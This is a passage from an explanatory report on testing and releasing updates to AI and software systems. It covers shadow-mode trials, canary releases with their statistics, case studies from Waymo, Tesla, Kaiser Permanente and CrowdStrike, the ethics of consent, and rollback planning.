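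The same researchers argue that hospitals need to run such trials locally. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce CANAIRI, an international consortium that is writing guidance for silent trials. They see a major gap in evidence about how AI products perform at the specific sites that use them. A local trial can measure accuracy and fairness among a hospital's own patients. It can also help the hospital choose its risk thresholds, check data security and find out whether the model fits into the working day. In Toronto, the team found that the software took less than a minute to produce a prediction and that 68% of the 44 families surveyed supported the use of AI in their child's care.

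McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory. She also co-wrote both the scoping review and the Toronto paper, so these sources are not independent of one another. The Toronto result still supports her argument, because the fault lay in how one hospital stored its images, and a manufacturer testing elsewhere might never have seen it. A mandatory trial for every update would burden a small hospital, which might need years to collect enough cases to measure a change in sensitivity. It could still manage a short run that checks inputs, error rates and the share of patients flagged, and such a run would have caught the Toronto fault.

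### Shadow mode in cars

Car makers can run shadow tests on their customers' vehicles. In a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018, Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The company said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its technology this way. Tesla compared the new features' outputs with those of Autopilot, the driver-assistance system already in the cars, and with what the drivers did.

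As with recorded scenes, the comparison works better for perception than for planning (deciding where the car should go next), because a shadow planner never drives the car. Researchers call this open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a real or simulated car and must respond to the results of its own decisions.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored planners from 0 to 100 in scenes taken from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measured how closely a planner's path matched the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score measured collisions, progress, comfort and rule-following while the planner drove for 15 seconds among simulated vehicles that reacted to it.

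| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that receives only the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 72 |
| Rule-based planner that simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| Formula over 20 years old that follows the lane and keeps a safe gap | 38 | 77 |

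The planner with the best open-loop score received no information about other vehicles. Over a few seconds, a human driver mostly continues along the lane at a similar speed, so a planner can match the human path by extending the car's current motion. When this planner controlled the car, its small errors accumulated, and in one scene it left the road. The old formula drove safely in the same scene but lost open-loop points because it chose a different lane from the human.

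*Parting with Misconceptions* may overstate the old formula's performance, because the simulated traffic followed the same formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, warns about this. But Dauner and colleagues also ran the test with other vehicles replaying their recorded paths, and the formula still scored 76 against 50 for the small network.

More recent planners also do worse when they drive than when they plan from positions a human driver has reached. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released research models on 269 turns at junctions in three photorealistic simulators. When four of these models planned turns from positions that a human driver had reached, 86% to 95% of their plans succeeded. When the same four drove, they passed only 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule for passing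 was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

A heading error of a few degrees often caused the failures. When the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. The researchers also corrected the plans for 71 failed turns to account for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. This made 36 of the turns succeed, while turning the plans by the same angle in a random direction made only 3 succeed. Shadow mode would hide this weakness because the human or the old version keeps steering the car back to a sensible position, so the new version never has to recover from its own mistakes.

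These figures come from simulators and research models, so they do not measure how often a production car would fail. The results also depend on the simulator. Five models, including one the researchers trained, passed 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had used and 36% on the others.

Better scoring makes open-loop tests a better, but still imperfect, predictor of closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same planners. Distance from the human path did not significantly predict closed-loop performance across seven planners. A newer open-loop score based on collisions, road boundaries and progress ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One very cautious planner came third in open loop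 but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

Eight planners is a small sample, and any open-loop score has the same weakness as replayed scenes, because other road users do not respond to the planner. Wang and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests therefore under-penalise aggressive driving, such as cutting in front of another car.

However, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published evidence that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. For its technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers trained increasingly large models of one design. As they used more computing power, closed-loop failures fell steadily, in much the same way as open-loop errors. When a new version has the same design as the old one, as it often does, an improved shadow score is therefore better evidence than it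 would be for a planner built differently. But the score describes an average trend, so it can't show that a particular turn is safe. Engineers can still use the cases where the versions disagree, by rebuilding them in a simulator and letting the new version drive.

### Loans nobody made and trades nobody placed

Banks call the model in use the champion and the candidate the challenger. When both score the same loan applicants, the bank follows the champion's decisions, so it sees repayments only from applicants the champion approves. If each model would approve 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, the bank would see no repayments from any applicants that only the challenger approved.

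| | Challenger approves | Challenger refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion approves** | 5,400 loans, 240 defaults | 600 loans, 60 defaults |
| **Champion refuses** | 600 applicants, outcome unknown | 3,400 applicants, outcome unknown |

The champion's loans produce 300 defaults. The challenger would have avoided 60 of these by refusing 600 of the champion's borrowers, but it would have lent to 600 other people. By this measure, the challenger would be better if 5% of them had defaulted, for a total of 270, and worse if 20% had, for a total of 360. The bank has no repayment records for these people, however long it runs the comparison.

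Analysts try to fill the gap with reject inference, methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Many of these methods assume that a refused applicant would repay like an accepted one with similar data. That assumption fails if loan officers refused people for reasons missing from the data, and the bank cannot test it on its own loans. Credit records can show how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and the records lack outcomes for people whom every lender refused. The bank can get direct evidence only by lending to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which is no longer shadow mode. The problem does not arise for an update that only tightens lending, because the bank has outcomes for everyone the challenger would approve.

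With a trading model, the bank or fund can see what the market did after each simulated trade, but not how a real trade would have moved it. Suppose a shadow version logs an order to buy 100,000 shares at $20.00, with a predicted profit of 3 cents a share, or $3,000. Sellers are offering only 10,000 shares at that price, another 20,000 at $20.02 and 70,000 at $20.05. Buying them all would cost an average of about $20.04 a share, nearly 4 cents above the logged price, and the trade would lose about $900. Other traders might also notice the buying and raise their prices further.

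Simulated orders that wait for a better price are hard to evaluate because the team has to guess whether anyone would have traded with them. Traders can subtract an estimated cost, based on the firm's past orders, from the simulated results. This is reasonable for small orders in busy markets but becomes unreliable when the new version trades in larger amounts or in different shares from the old one.

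### How people respond

In shadow mode, nobody acts on the new version's outputs, so patients, drivers and traders cannot respond to them. In the game with the AI adviser Marvin, described in the previous section, a shadow run would have shown only that Marvin had become more accurate, not that some workers would earn less. A hospital team can count how many alerts the new version would have sent each night, but it cannot tell whether nurses would start to ignore them.

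Medical researchers therefore treat accuracy and benefit to patients as separate questions. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to measure how a model behaves under live conditions, followed by experiments that measure patient outcomes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) also separates monitoring a model's performance from estimating its effect on patients, and proposes trial designs that allow the model to change.

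Car makers can study some human reactions before release by putting people in a simulator. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that General Motors has tested its driver-assistance systems on hundreds of volunteers seated in real cars surrounded by a projected world, recording their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress. But volunteers who know they are in a simulator may be more attentive than a commuter in the third month of owning the car.

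Shadow mode is worth running despite these limits. It takes computing power and staff time and delays the release somewhat, but it exposes people to very little new risk as long as the new version stays blocked from taking outside actions. It lets the team find missing fields, altered file formats and changes in the patients before anyone relies on the new version. Doctors in Toronto would probably have noticed within days that the kidney model flagged every child. A fault affecting only one scanner's images would have been much harder for them to notice, but a team could find it in shadow mode by comparing logged outputs across scanners, without putting a child at risk.

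## Releasing to a small share first

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley. A busy web service can get plenty of data from 1% of its traffic within minutes, but few hospitals or taxi fleets can. Because they have fewer cases, the choice of who gets an update first, and for how long, matters much more.

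### Choosing who gets it

A team can assign the new version to single patients, wards, whole hospitals, vehicles, cities or customer accounts. Small units give more independent comparisons, but the two versions can interfere with each other. A nurse who gets alerts from the new version for one patient and the old version for the next will carry habits from one patient to the other. Google describes the same problem on the web, where the new version's response can change a user's next request, which the old version then handles.

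Assigning whole wards avoids most of this interference but yields less information per patient, because patients on the same ward share staff and equipment and so tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has m patients and the outcomes of two patients on the same ward have a correlation of ρ, n patients provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 wards of 50 patients and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

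Lenders can assign individual applicants to either model, which gives them some of the repayment records that shadow mode could not, but a small share yields very few. In the earlier example, the challenger would have lent to 600 applicants whom the champion refused, and it was the better model if fewer than 10% of them defaulted. If the bank gives 5% of applicants to the challenger, it makes 30 such loans, which would average three defaults at a 10% default rate. Two defaults or five would not show which model is better. Trading algorithms are even harder to compare because both versions trade in the same market and each affects the other's prices, so firms cap the new version's orders, as some regulators require.

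Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the version they get and differences due to chance. Netflix runs its canary releases as randomised experiments for this reason, and *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes them in detail. Many hospitals would rather start with a keen department that has good technical support. This is a reasonable way to find broken software, because keen staff report problems, but their results will probably make the new version look better than it is. A team can start at a chosen site to find the obvious faults, then pick the next sites at random.

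### Comparing both versions over the same period

If no group stays on the old version, a team can only compare results from before and after the update. Google notes that a team releasing on a Monday would then be comparing a weekend with working days. Similarly, a hospital that updated in December would be comparing autumn with the flu season. Meta compares servers that have a change with a matched group that does not. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026), this accounts for daily and weekly cycles that would otherwise push a metric past a fixed limit.

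A control group can still mislead when both groups get worse together. *Canary analysis* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) says that Google's automated tool checks whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the control, without trying to establish that either is healthy. Suppose an updated model sends a radiology department so many false alarms that patients in both groups wait equally long. Comparing the groups would not reveal the delay, so the team also needs some absolute limits, such as a maximum wait for an urgent scan.

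*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that when a team retrains a model because the data changed, that change may also have corrupted the new version. If a faulty laboratory feed ran for a month and the model learned from that month's data, the new version could beat the old one while the fault lasted and do worse once someone repaired the feed.

A measure can also mislead if it covers time before the release began. Google gives the example of judging a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, which includes errors from before the release. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged an update after two weeks by 30-day readmissions, because most of the patients counted would have gone home under the old version.

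### How much a small group can show

If an event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A canary release with no serious errors in 500 patients is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6%.

Usually the event already happens under the old version, and the team wants to know whether it has become more common. To detect a doubling with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of raising the alarm if the rate really has doubled), the canary has to run until the old version would have produced about m events:

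m = [(1.645 + 0.842) / (2 × (√2 − 1))]² ≈ 9

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power. An exact calculation gives very similar results. If the team expects 9 events and raises the alarm at 15 or more, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting a doubling.

Suppose 50 vehicles get the new version and each drives 150 miles a day, for a total of 7,500 miles a day. Testing for a fault that the old version showed once per 1,000 miles takes 9,000 miles, or just over a day. Testing for a type of crash that happens once per million miles takes 9 million miles, or 1,200 days. These rates and mileages are illustrative and do not come from any operator.

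| Normal frequency | Miles needed | 50 vehicles | 500 vehicles | 5,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 miles | 9,000 | 1.2 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 900,000 | 120 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Once per million miles | 9 million | 1,200 days | 120 days | 12 days |

No developer would wait 1,200 days, since several newer versions would have come out by then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. If each vehicle drove 150 miles a day, a fleet of that size would need about two weeks to show that the rate of a once-per-million-mile crash had doubled. By then nearly every passenger would be riding with the new version, so a canary release can't protect people from a moderate rise in a rare harm.

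Releasing to a small share first can protect people from a large rise in crashes. A tenfold rise in the same type of crash takes about 330,000 miles to detect, which the 50 vehicles would drive in 44 days, and two crashes would be enough to signal the rise. A month without a crash would not rule out a rise that large. The vehicles would have driven 225,000 miles, and by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as one crash per 75,000 miles, 13 times the old rate.

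The figure of 9 events assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate from a control group of the same size, each group needs enough exposure for about 18 events at the old rate. In a 5% release, the team can use everyone else as the control at no extra expense. That control group is 19 times the size of the canary, so the canary needs enough exposure for only about 9.5 events at the old rate.

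Developers can also count more common events that tend to precede the rare ones. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's predicted collision rate combines actual collisions with near-collisions and simulations of what might have happened. This lets developers detect a change in risk sooner, provided the update has not changed how often a near-collision turns into a crash. Hospitals can also wait a long time to detect a change in a rare event. If 1 patient in 200 normally suffers a certain complication, detecting a doubling of that rate takes 1,800 patients, and a ward that admits 30 a week would need more than a year.

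### Looking at the results every day

Teams check results as they arrive because patients or passengers could be harmed while they wait for a planned end date. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the results are checked only once. Each further check makes it more likely that an alarming result will occur by chance, and one such result is enough to stop the release. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate to about 14%, and 20 raise it to about 25%.

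Lindon and colleagues simulated the extreme case, with a test after every new pair of observations. They ran 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical, collecting up to 5,000 observations from each. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the runs. Their proposed sequential test, which allows for any number of checks, raised none.

Their test estimates, for each version, the share of observations that fall below every possible value, such as the share of films that start within one second. It draws a band of uncertainty around each of the two curves and raises the alarm when the bands separate at any point. With n observations and an allowed error rate α, a band that is valid for a single look extends this far either side of the curve:

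√( ln(2/α) / 2n )

The sequential band has to hold at every moment of the release, so it is wider:

0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n )

At 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the single-look band extends 4.3 percentage points either way and the sequential band 8.7. The sequential band needs about 4,000 observations to become as narrow, roughly four times the data, but it lets the team check results at any time and stop as soon as it sees serious harm. The researchers also add a rule for ending a successful release once the bands show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance set by the developer.

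Testing the whole distribution catches harm that doesn't show up in the average. If an update makes films start slightly faster for most viewers but much more slowly for those with poor connections, the average may not change.

In one real release, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds, and in another it detected failed playbacks after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The short detection times depend on a very large flow of data, quick outcomes, and the assumption that the timing of events stays stable during the test. The researchers say a long canary would probably violate that assumption.

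*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) deals with outcomes that arrive late. Its example is a memory leak, which may crash one device within minutes and another only after hours, while more devices keep joining the test. The method estimates how many devices would have crashed so far if all had received the new version, and how many if none had. It does not require devices to be alike or conditions to stay stable. In a Netflix release that split the test devices equally between versions, it detected extra crashes almost at once.

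Delay can also make a version look better or worse than it is. In a simulation by Lindon and Kallus, the new version produced rewards sooner but produced fewer of them, so it led at first and fell behind later. An updated screening model that finds the same cancers a year earlier could appear for a year to be finding more of them. The new method correctly measures what has happened so far but does not predict which version will be ahead next year, and Lindon and Kallus warn against declaring a winner early when conditions keep changing. The method also requires that versions be assigned at random and that one unit's version not affect another unit's outcome. Patients who share a nurse would violate the second requirement.

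A hospital that reviews its results monthly can use an older and simpler method from drug trials, which sets the number of reviews in advance and makes the test at each one stricter. With five reviews, a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### Widening the release

Google recommends monitoring only the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, in a small first stage, and leaving measures that need more data to larger, later stages. Meta's engineers similarly skip certain checks on the smallest groups, where random variation would hide any real effect. After each step, they wait for a set period and run the remaining checks before the software widens the release.

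That wait should include busy hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load. It should also cover at least one complete piece of work, which takes seconds for a web request but a whole hospital stay for a model that guides treatment. Google also advises against testing two releases at once, because their effects are then hard to tell apart.

As in a shadow run, the team should write its stopping rule in advance. Some parts of the rule don't need statistics. If a vehicle drives at a pedestrian it has plainly detected, the team should stop the rollout without waiting for 14 more cases. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can block or restrict a Waymo deployment, and that both have happened. The rule must also cover what to do when data stop arriving, because a monitor that receives no error reports may be broken.

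A rule can also be too sensitive. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating checks that often fire for no reason. Google suggests watching no more than about a dozen measures. Even with 12 independent measures, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Over a year, Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by improving the default checks and partly by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. The engineers could then see how many real faults a looser limit would have missed. Hospitals could test alarm limits on old records in the same way.

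### How Waymo, Tesla and a hospital system do it

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo state that each of the company's releases follows a plan fixed in advance and spreads in phases across the fleet and within each city, under extra monitoring. Waymo's Safety Board approves the plan, sets a maximum mileage and divides it among cities. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the size of the phases or the limits that would stop a release.

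Outsiders can infer the pace of Waymo's rollouts from the dates in its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Release | Start or release date | How far it had spread | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better handling of chains and gates | 7 November 2024 | Whole fleet by 26 December 2024 | 7 weeks |
| Version that introduced a school-bus fault | 20 August 2025 | "Broadly deployed" by mid-September 2025 | About 4 weeks |
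| School-bus fix | 5 November 2025 | All affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 | 12 days |
| Fix for freeway construction zones | 16 June 2026 | All driverless vehicles by 29 June 2026 | 13 days |

The first row comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on collisions with barriers, the next two from its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and the last from its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Based on these rows, an ordinary release appears to take one to two months and an urgent fix about two weeks. The first two intervals may be overestimates, because the date on a release could be the day engineers finished it rather than the day the first vehicle received it.

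A rollout that starts with a small share of vehicles can miss a fault, as Waymo's August 2025 software release shows. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' movements. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while children might have been crossing. The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, after the release had already spread widely. Waymo does not say how many school buses the first vehicles with the release encountered. If the fault occurred in 1 encounter in 100, they would have needed about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of it occurring at least once. Police issued 12 citations, and Waymo reports no collisions.

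The fix may not have worked fully. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. That count alone does not show that the fix failed, because it covers nearly a year after that date but only about two months before it.

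Waymo also limits exposure by road type. It restricted freeway driving in May 2026 after seven cars entered lanes under construction, and began to restore it on 25 June as the fix reached more cars. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November, and Waymo has again taken its cars off freeways. Waymo evidently could not tell from two weeks of rollout in June whether the problem was fixed.

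Tesla partly lets customers choose whether to get updates early. Its owner's manuals describe an "Advanced" setting for people who want updates as soon as they are available for their car. When the company widened access to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2021, it started with owners who had perfect scores on its own measure of careful driving. Such drivers are a sensible first group, but they probably correct more of the software's mistakes, in which case their crash record would understate the danger to everyone else.

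Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, introduced a model that warns of deteriorating patients in stages. Nineteen hospitals in Northern California started using it at different times between August 2016 and February 2019, so the hospitals still waiting could serve as a control group. Among patients whose scores reached the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower, after statistical adjustment, at hospitals where staff received the alerts. The hospitals did not start in random order, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. This was a first release, not an update, but it shows that a hospital system can stage a release slowly enough to compare deaths at hospitals with and without the model.

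### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file of new attack-detection settings that crashed Windows (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review*, 2024). The file contained no retrained model, but an AI supplier could distribute a new threshold or prompt the same way.

Sologic, a firm that teaches root-cause analysis, explains that the fault was a small mismatch between one part of the software, which expected 21 input values, and another, which supplied 20. Earlier files had not made the software examine the 21st value, but the new one did, and the software tried to read memory that was not there. An automated checker that should have rejected the file also had a bug, and the company relied on tests it had run in March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage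 on content configuration update*.

KL and colleagues write that the crash hit 8.5 million Windows machines, grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals on several continents. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption in the networks of more than 750 US hospitals. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* also lists banking among the affected industries, but doesn't specify how many banks or which services. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

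CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its software but sent detection settings to everyone at once, so a hospital that had stayed one version behind still received the faulty file. If the company had started with 1% of machines and the same proportion had crashed, the outage would have hit about 85,000 computers. Crashes that happen within minutes are also the easiest faults for a canary release to catch.

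Security companies have a reason to hurry, since machines without the new settings stay open to attack. But an hour's delay would have been enough here. According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), CrowdStrike has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks for these files. It also promised customers more control over when the files arrive.

### Does going first require consent?

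A team that randomly assigns people to a canary release and compares their outcomes with a control group's is doing much of what a clinical trial does, and trials normally require consent. People in the first group bear a risk partly for the benefit of those who get the update later. They might reasonably want to know they are in that group, particularly if the update changes a diagnosis or treatment.

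The main argument against requiring consent is that the alternative is usually to give everyone the update at once, which isn't considered research. Suppose a faulty update seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000 at hospitals that treat 20,000 patients a month. If staff take a month to notice, releasing it everywhere harms 20 people. Releasing it to 5% of patients harms one a month, so even if staff take four months to notice the fault in the smaller group, it harms four. Before random assignment, every patient has a lower risk of harm under the staged release. It would be odd to require consent only for the safer method, and a hospital might respond by dropping the control group and learning less.

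Asking for consent can also bias the comparison, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Individual consent is hardly practical for a model that reorders a radiologist's worklist, because moving one patient up moves others down.

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to decide whether to keep its own update often falls outside that definition, while one that wants to answer a question for other hospitals falls inside it. An ethics board can still waive consent for research if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver and several other conditions hold. Purpose is an awkward test, though, because patients face the same risk whatever the hospital plans to do with the results.

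The argument that a staged release lowers total harm also depends on choosing the first sites fairly. If the same hospital always goes first because it is convenient, its patients face every faulty update while patients elsewhere face almost none. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo divides its mileage according to how well it understands each location, and not so as to disfavour any of them, but this does not necessarily share the risk equally. A health system could rotate which site goes first, as long as each site has the staff to spot problems.

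Individual consent seems unnecessary for a routine update that has passed its earlier tests, when clinicians can override the model and the hospital would otherwise install the update for everyone. The case for consent is much stronger when the release adds procedures that patients would not otherwise have, withholds a version the team already has good reason to think is better, or lets the model act without a clinician's review. In cases between these, a hospital can tell patients that it is introducing the update in stages and have people outside the project review the plan and the stopping rule.

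On the road, only some of the people at risk can consent. A passenger can decline a driverless taxi and a Tesla owner can decline an update, but a cyclist in the next lane can't decline either. Public authorities have to decide for the cyclist, as California's did when they barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

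## Rolling back a bad release

Stopping a rollout keeps a faulty version from reaching more people, but those who already have it need a replacement. Going back to the old version is usually the quickest remedy. It works only if the team has prepared for it, because the old version may no longer be compatible with the software and data around it.

### What to prepare before the release

Old weights can give dangerous outputs if the team restores them without their old settings. Suppose a model that predicts kidney failure took creatinine, a blood measurement, in milligrams per decilitre, and an update changed the preprocessing to micromoles per litre. If the hospital restores only the weights, the old model receives a healthy patient's 1.0 as 88 and rates the patient as gravely ill. Besides the preprocessing, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* lists the code, data, prompts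 and computing environment among the things to restore with the weights. Thresholds also need restoring, since a score of 0.3 can mean a different risk in each version. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, adds calibration, the adjustment that turns raw scores into realistic probabilities.

The most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data, according to *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. For example, an update might record a patient's risk as "high" or "low" where the old version recorded a percentage. After a day, the records would contain words that the old version cannot read.

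AWS splits a change of data format into two releases. After the first, every server can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, a few days later, switches the servers to writing the new format. If it goes wrong, the team can return to the first release, which can read everything written so far. The team can't go back further, because earlier releases can't read the new format, which is why AWS waits those few days. Its engineers also check that the first release has reached every server, because any server they missed couldn't read the new data.

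The team should also rehearse the restore. AWS engineers do this in a copy of the live system. They install the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then reverse the steps. The developers of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, warn that a system may not return to its original state after a rollback, and that testers often forget to check this (quoted in Willison, 2022). To check an AI model, the team can rerun a few thousand stored inputs after the rehearsal and compare the results with the old version's original outputs. The FDA's guidance on change plans also mentions rollback.

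Someone has to be able to stop the model at any hour without first finding the cause or asking permission. A needless stop usually loses a few hours of the update's benefits, whereas a late one can do far more harm. Restarting is less urgent and can require more signatures. In a hospital, the senior nurse on duty might be allowed to turn off an alert at 3 a.m., even if only the manufacturer can reinstall the earlier version. Customers of a general-purpose language model often depend on the supplier to restore the earlier version too, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

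### Numeric triggers

Software can apply some triggers by itself. The system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests each retrained model on part of the live data and returns to the old one in any of these cases:

- The new version's accuracy falls below the old version's by more than a set margin.
- The new version does worse than always guessing the most common answer.
- Several checks in a row find corrupted inputs, such as a measurement that has frozen at one value or whose average has moved by more than three standard deviations.
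- The correct answers needed for the comparison do not arrive before a deadline.

The first two triggers need correct answers, which may take months to arrive in medicine or lending. Disagreement between the versions can be measured at once, but it is a poor trigger on its own because a good new version will constantly disagree with an old one that changes in the world have made wrong. The system therefore checks whether three things are true together: the new version gives the same answer in every case, the old version's answers still vary, and the two often disagree. The Toronto kidney model, which flagged every child, would have set off this alarm if an older version had been running beside it.

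The accuracy trigger is a simple margin, not a significance test, and the researchers acknowledge that checking it repeatedly causes extra false rollbacks. That may be acceptable when a rollback is easy and safe. For a slow or uncertain measure, such as sensitivity based on a few dozen patients, the trigger can alert a person instead of rolling back the release. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system for gradually changing the inputs to models in service. The software pauses or reverses a change when a measure crosses its limit, and operators can also reverse it by hand.

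After a rollback, an automatic retraining system may produce the same bad version again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* prevents this with a waiting period that depends on what caused the rollback. If the inputs were corrupt, the system doesn't retrain until it has received 200 consecutive clean cases or a time limit has passed. If the new version simply performed badly, the system can retrain during the waiting period only if the old version's accuracy has fallen sharply, the inputs are clean and enough correct answers are available.

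### When no version can be trusted

If the inputs are corrupt, both the new and the previous version of the model may be unsafe. A radiology department can go back to reading scans in order of arrival if enough staff are on duty and still know how to work without the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* suggests fixed rules or a simpler model as a substitute, which would at least keep the most urgent referrals at the front of the queue.

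A car with driver assistance can hand control to its driver, but it has to give enough warning. A driverless car needs somewhere to stop, and stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly to the next exit. A trading firm can disconnect from the market in seconds, but it then has to cancel any orders still open at the exchanges and remains exposed to price changes on whatever it has already bought.

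### Roll back, fix forward or switch off

While engineers work on a permanent correction, the team has to choose what to run in the meantime.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Nobody knows the cause yet, the old version is recent, and the team has rehearsed the restore | Users lose the update's improvements and get the old version's faults back |
| Fix forward | Engineers know the cause and the harm is mild, or the old version can no longer run | The fault stays live until the correction is ready, and the correction is itself a new, hastily tested update |
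| Switch the function off | Both versions are unsafe and users can manage without the function | Users lose any protection the function gave them |

The best option is the one that does the least harm per day. In the earlier example with 30 losses and 40 gains, if all the errors were equally serious, a hospital would do better to keep the new version until the correction is ready. If the losses were missed strokes and the gains were minor, it should roll back at once.

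This comparison assumes the team knows how far the fault extends, which it rarely does on the first day. The old version has been in service for months, and the new one may have other faults that no one has noticed yet. That is a good reason to roll back when the figures are close or missing.

Once one site has rolled back, the others have to decide whether to do the same. AWS advises its customers to consider rolling back other environments that the same fault could affect, even if they show no problem yet. If the fault seems specific to one site, the other sites can wait for a corrected release.

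Rollback is a poor choice when the old version has a known hazard worse than the new version's fault. If Waymo had found a moderate new fault in its school-bus fix of November 2025, rolling back would have restored the software that drove past stopped school buses. In 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways instead of returning them to earlier software. This removed the hazard of freeway construction zones, but riders lost freeway service.

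The old version may also no longer fit the data. Fraudsters change their methods, and a hospital may replace its laboratory equipment in the same week as the update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested rollback on 13 streams of changing data, including electricity, airline and weather records. It added a canary test with rollback to a policy of retraining whenever the data seemed to change. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, the addition made the overall result worse on 11 streams and better on only one. It rejected many new versions that would have been improvements, with up to 57 rollbacks in a single run.

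This is good evidence against rolling back too readily when data change quickly and retraining is cheap. It carries less weight for a hospital, because the researchers counted every wrong prediction as equally harmful, and a canary test exists largely to catch the rare version that does serious harm. A team can reduce the uncertainty by running the old version in shadow mode for a while after the release, so that it knows whether that version still works on current data before it has to roll back.

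### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused it to make millions of unwanted trades, and an attempted rollback caused more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

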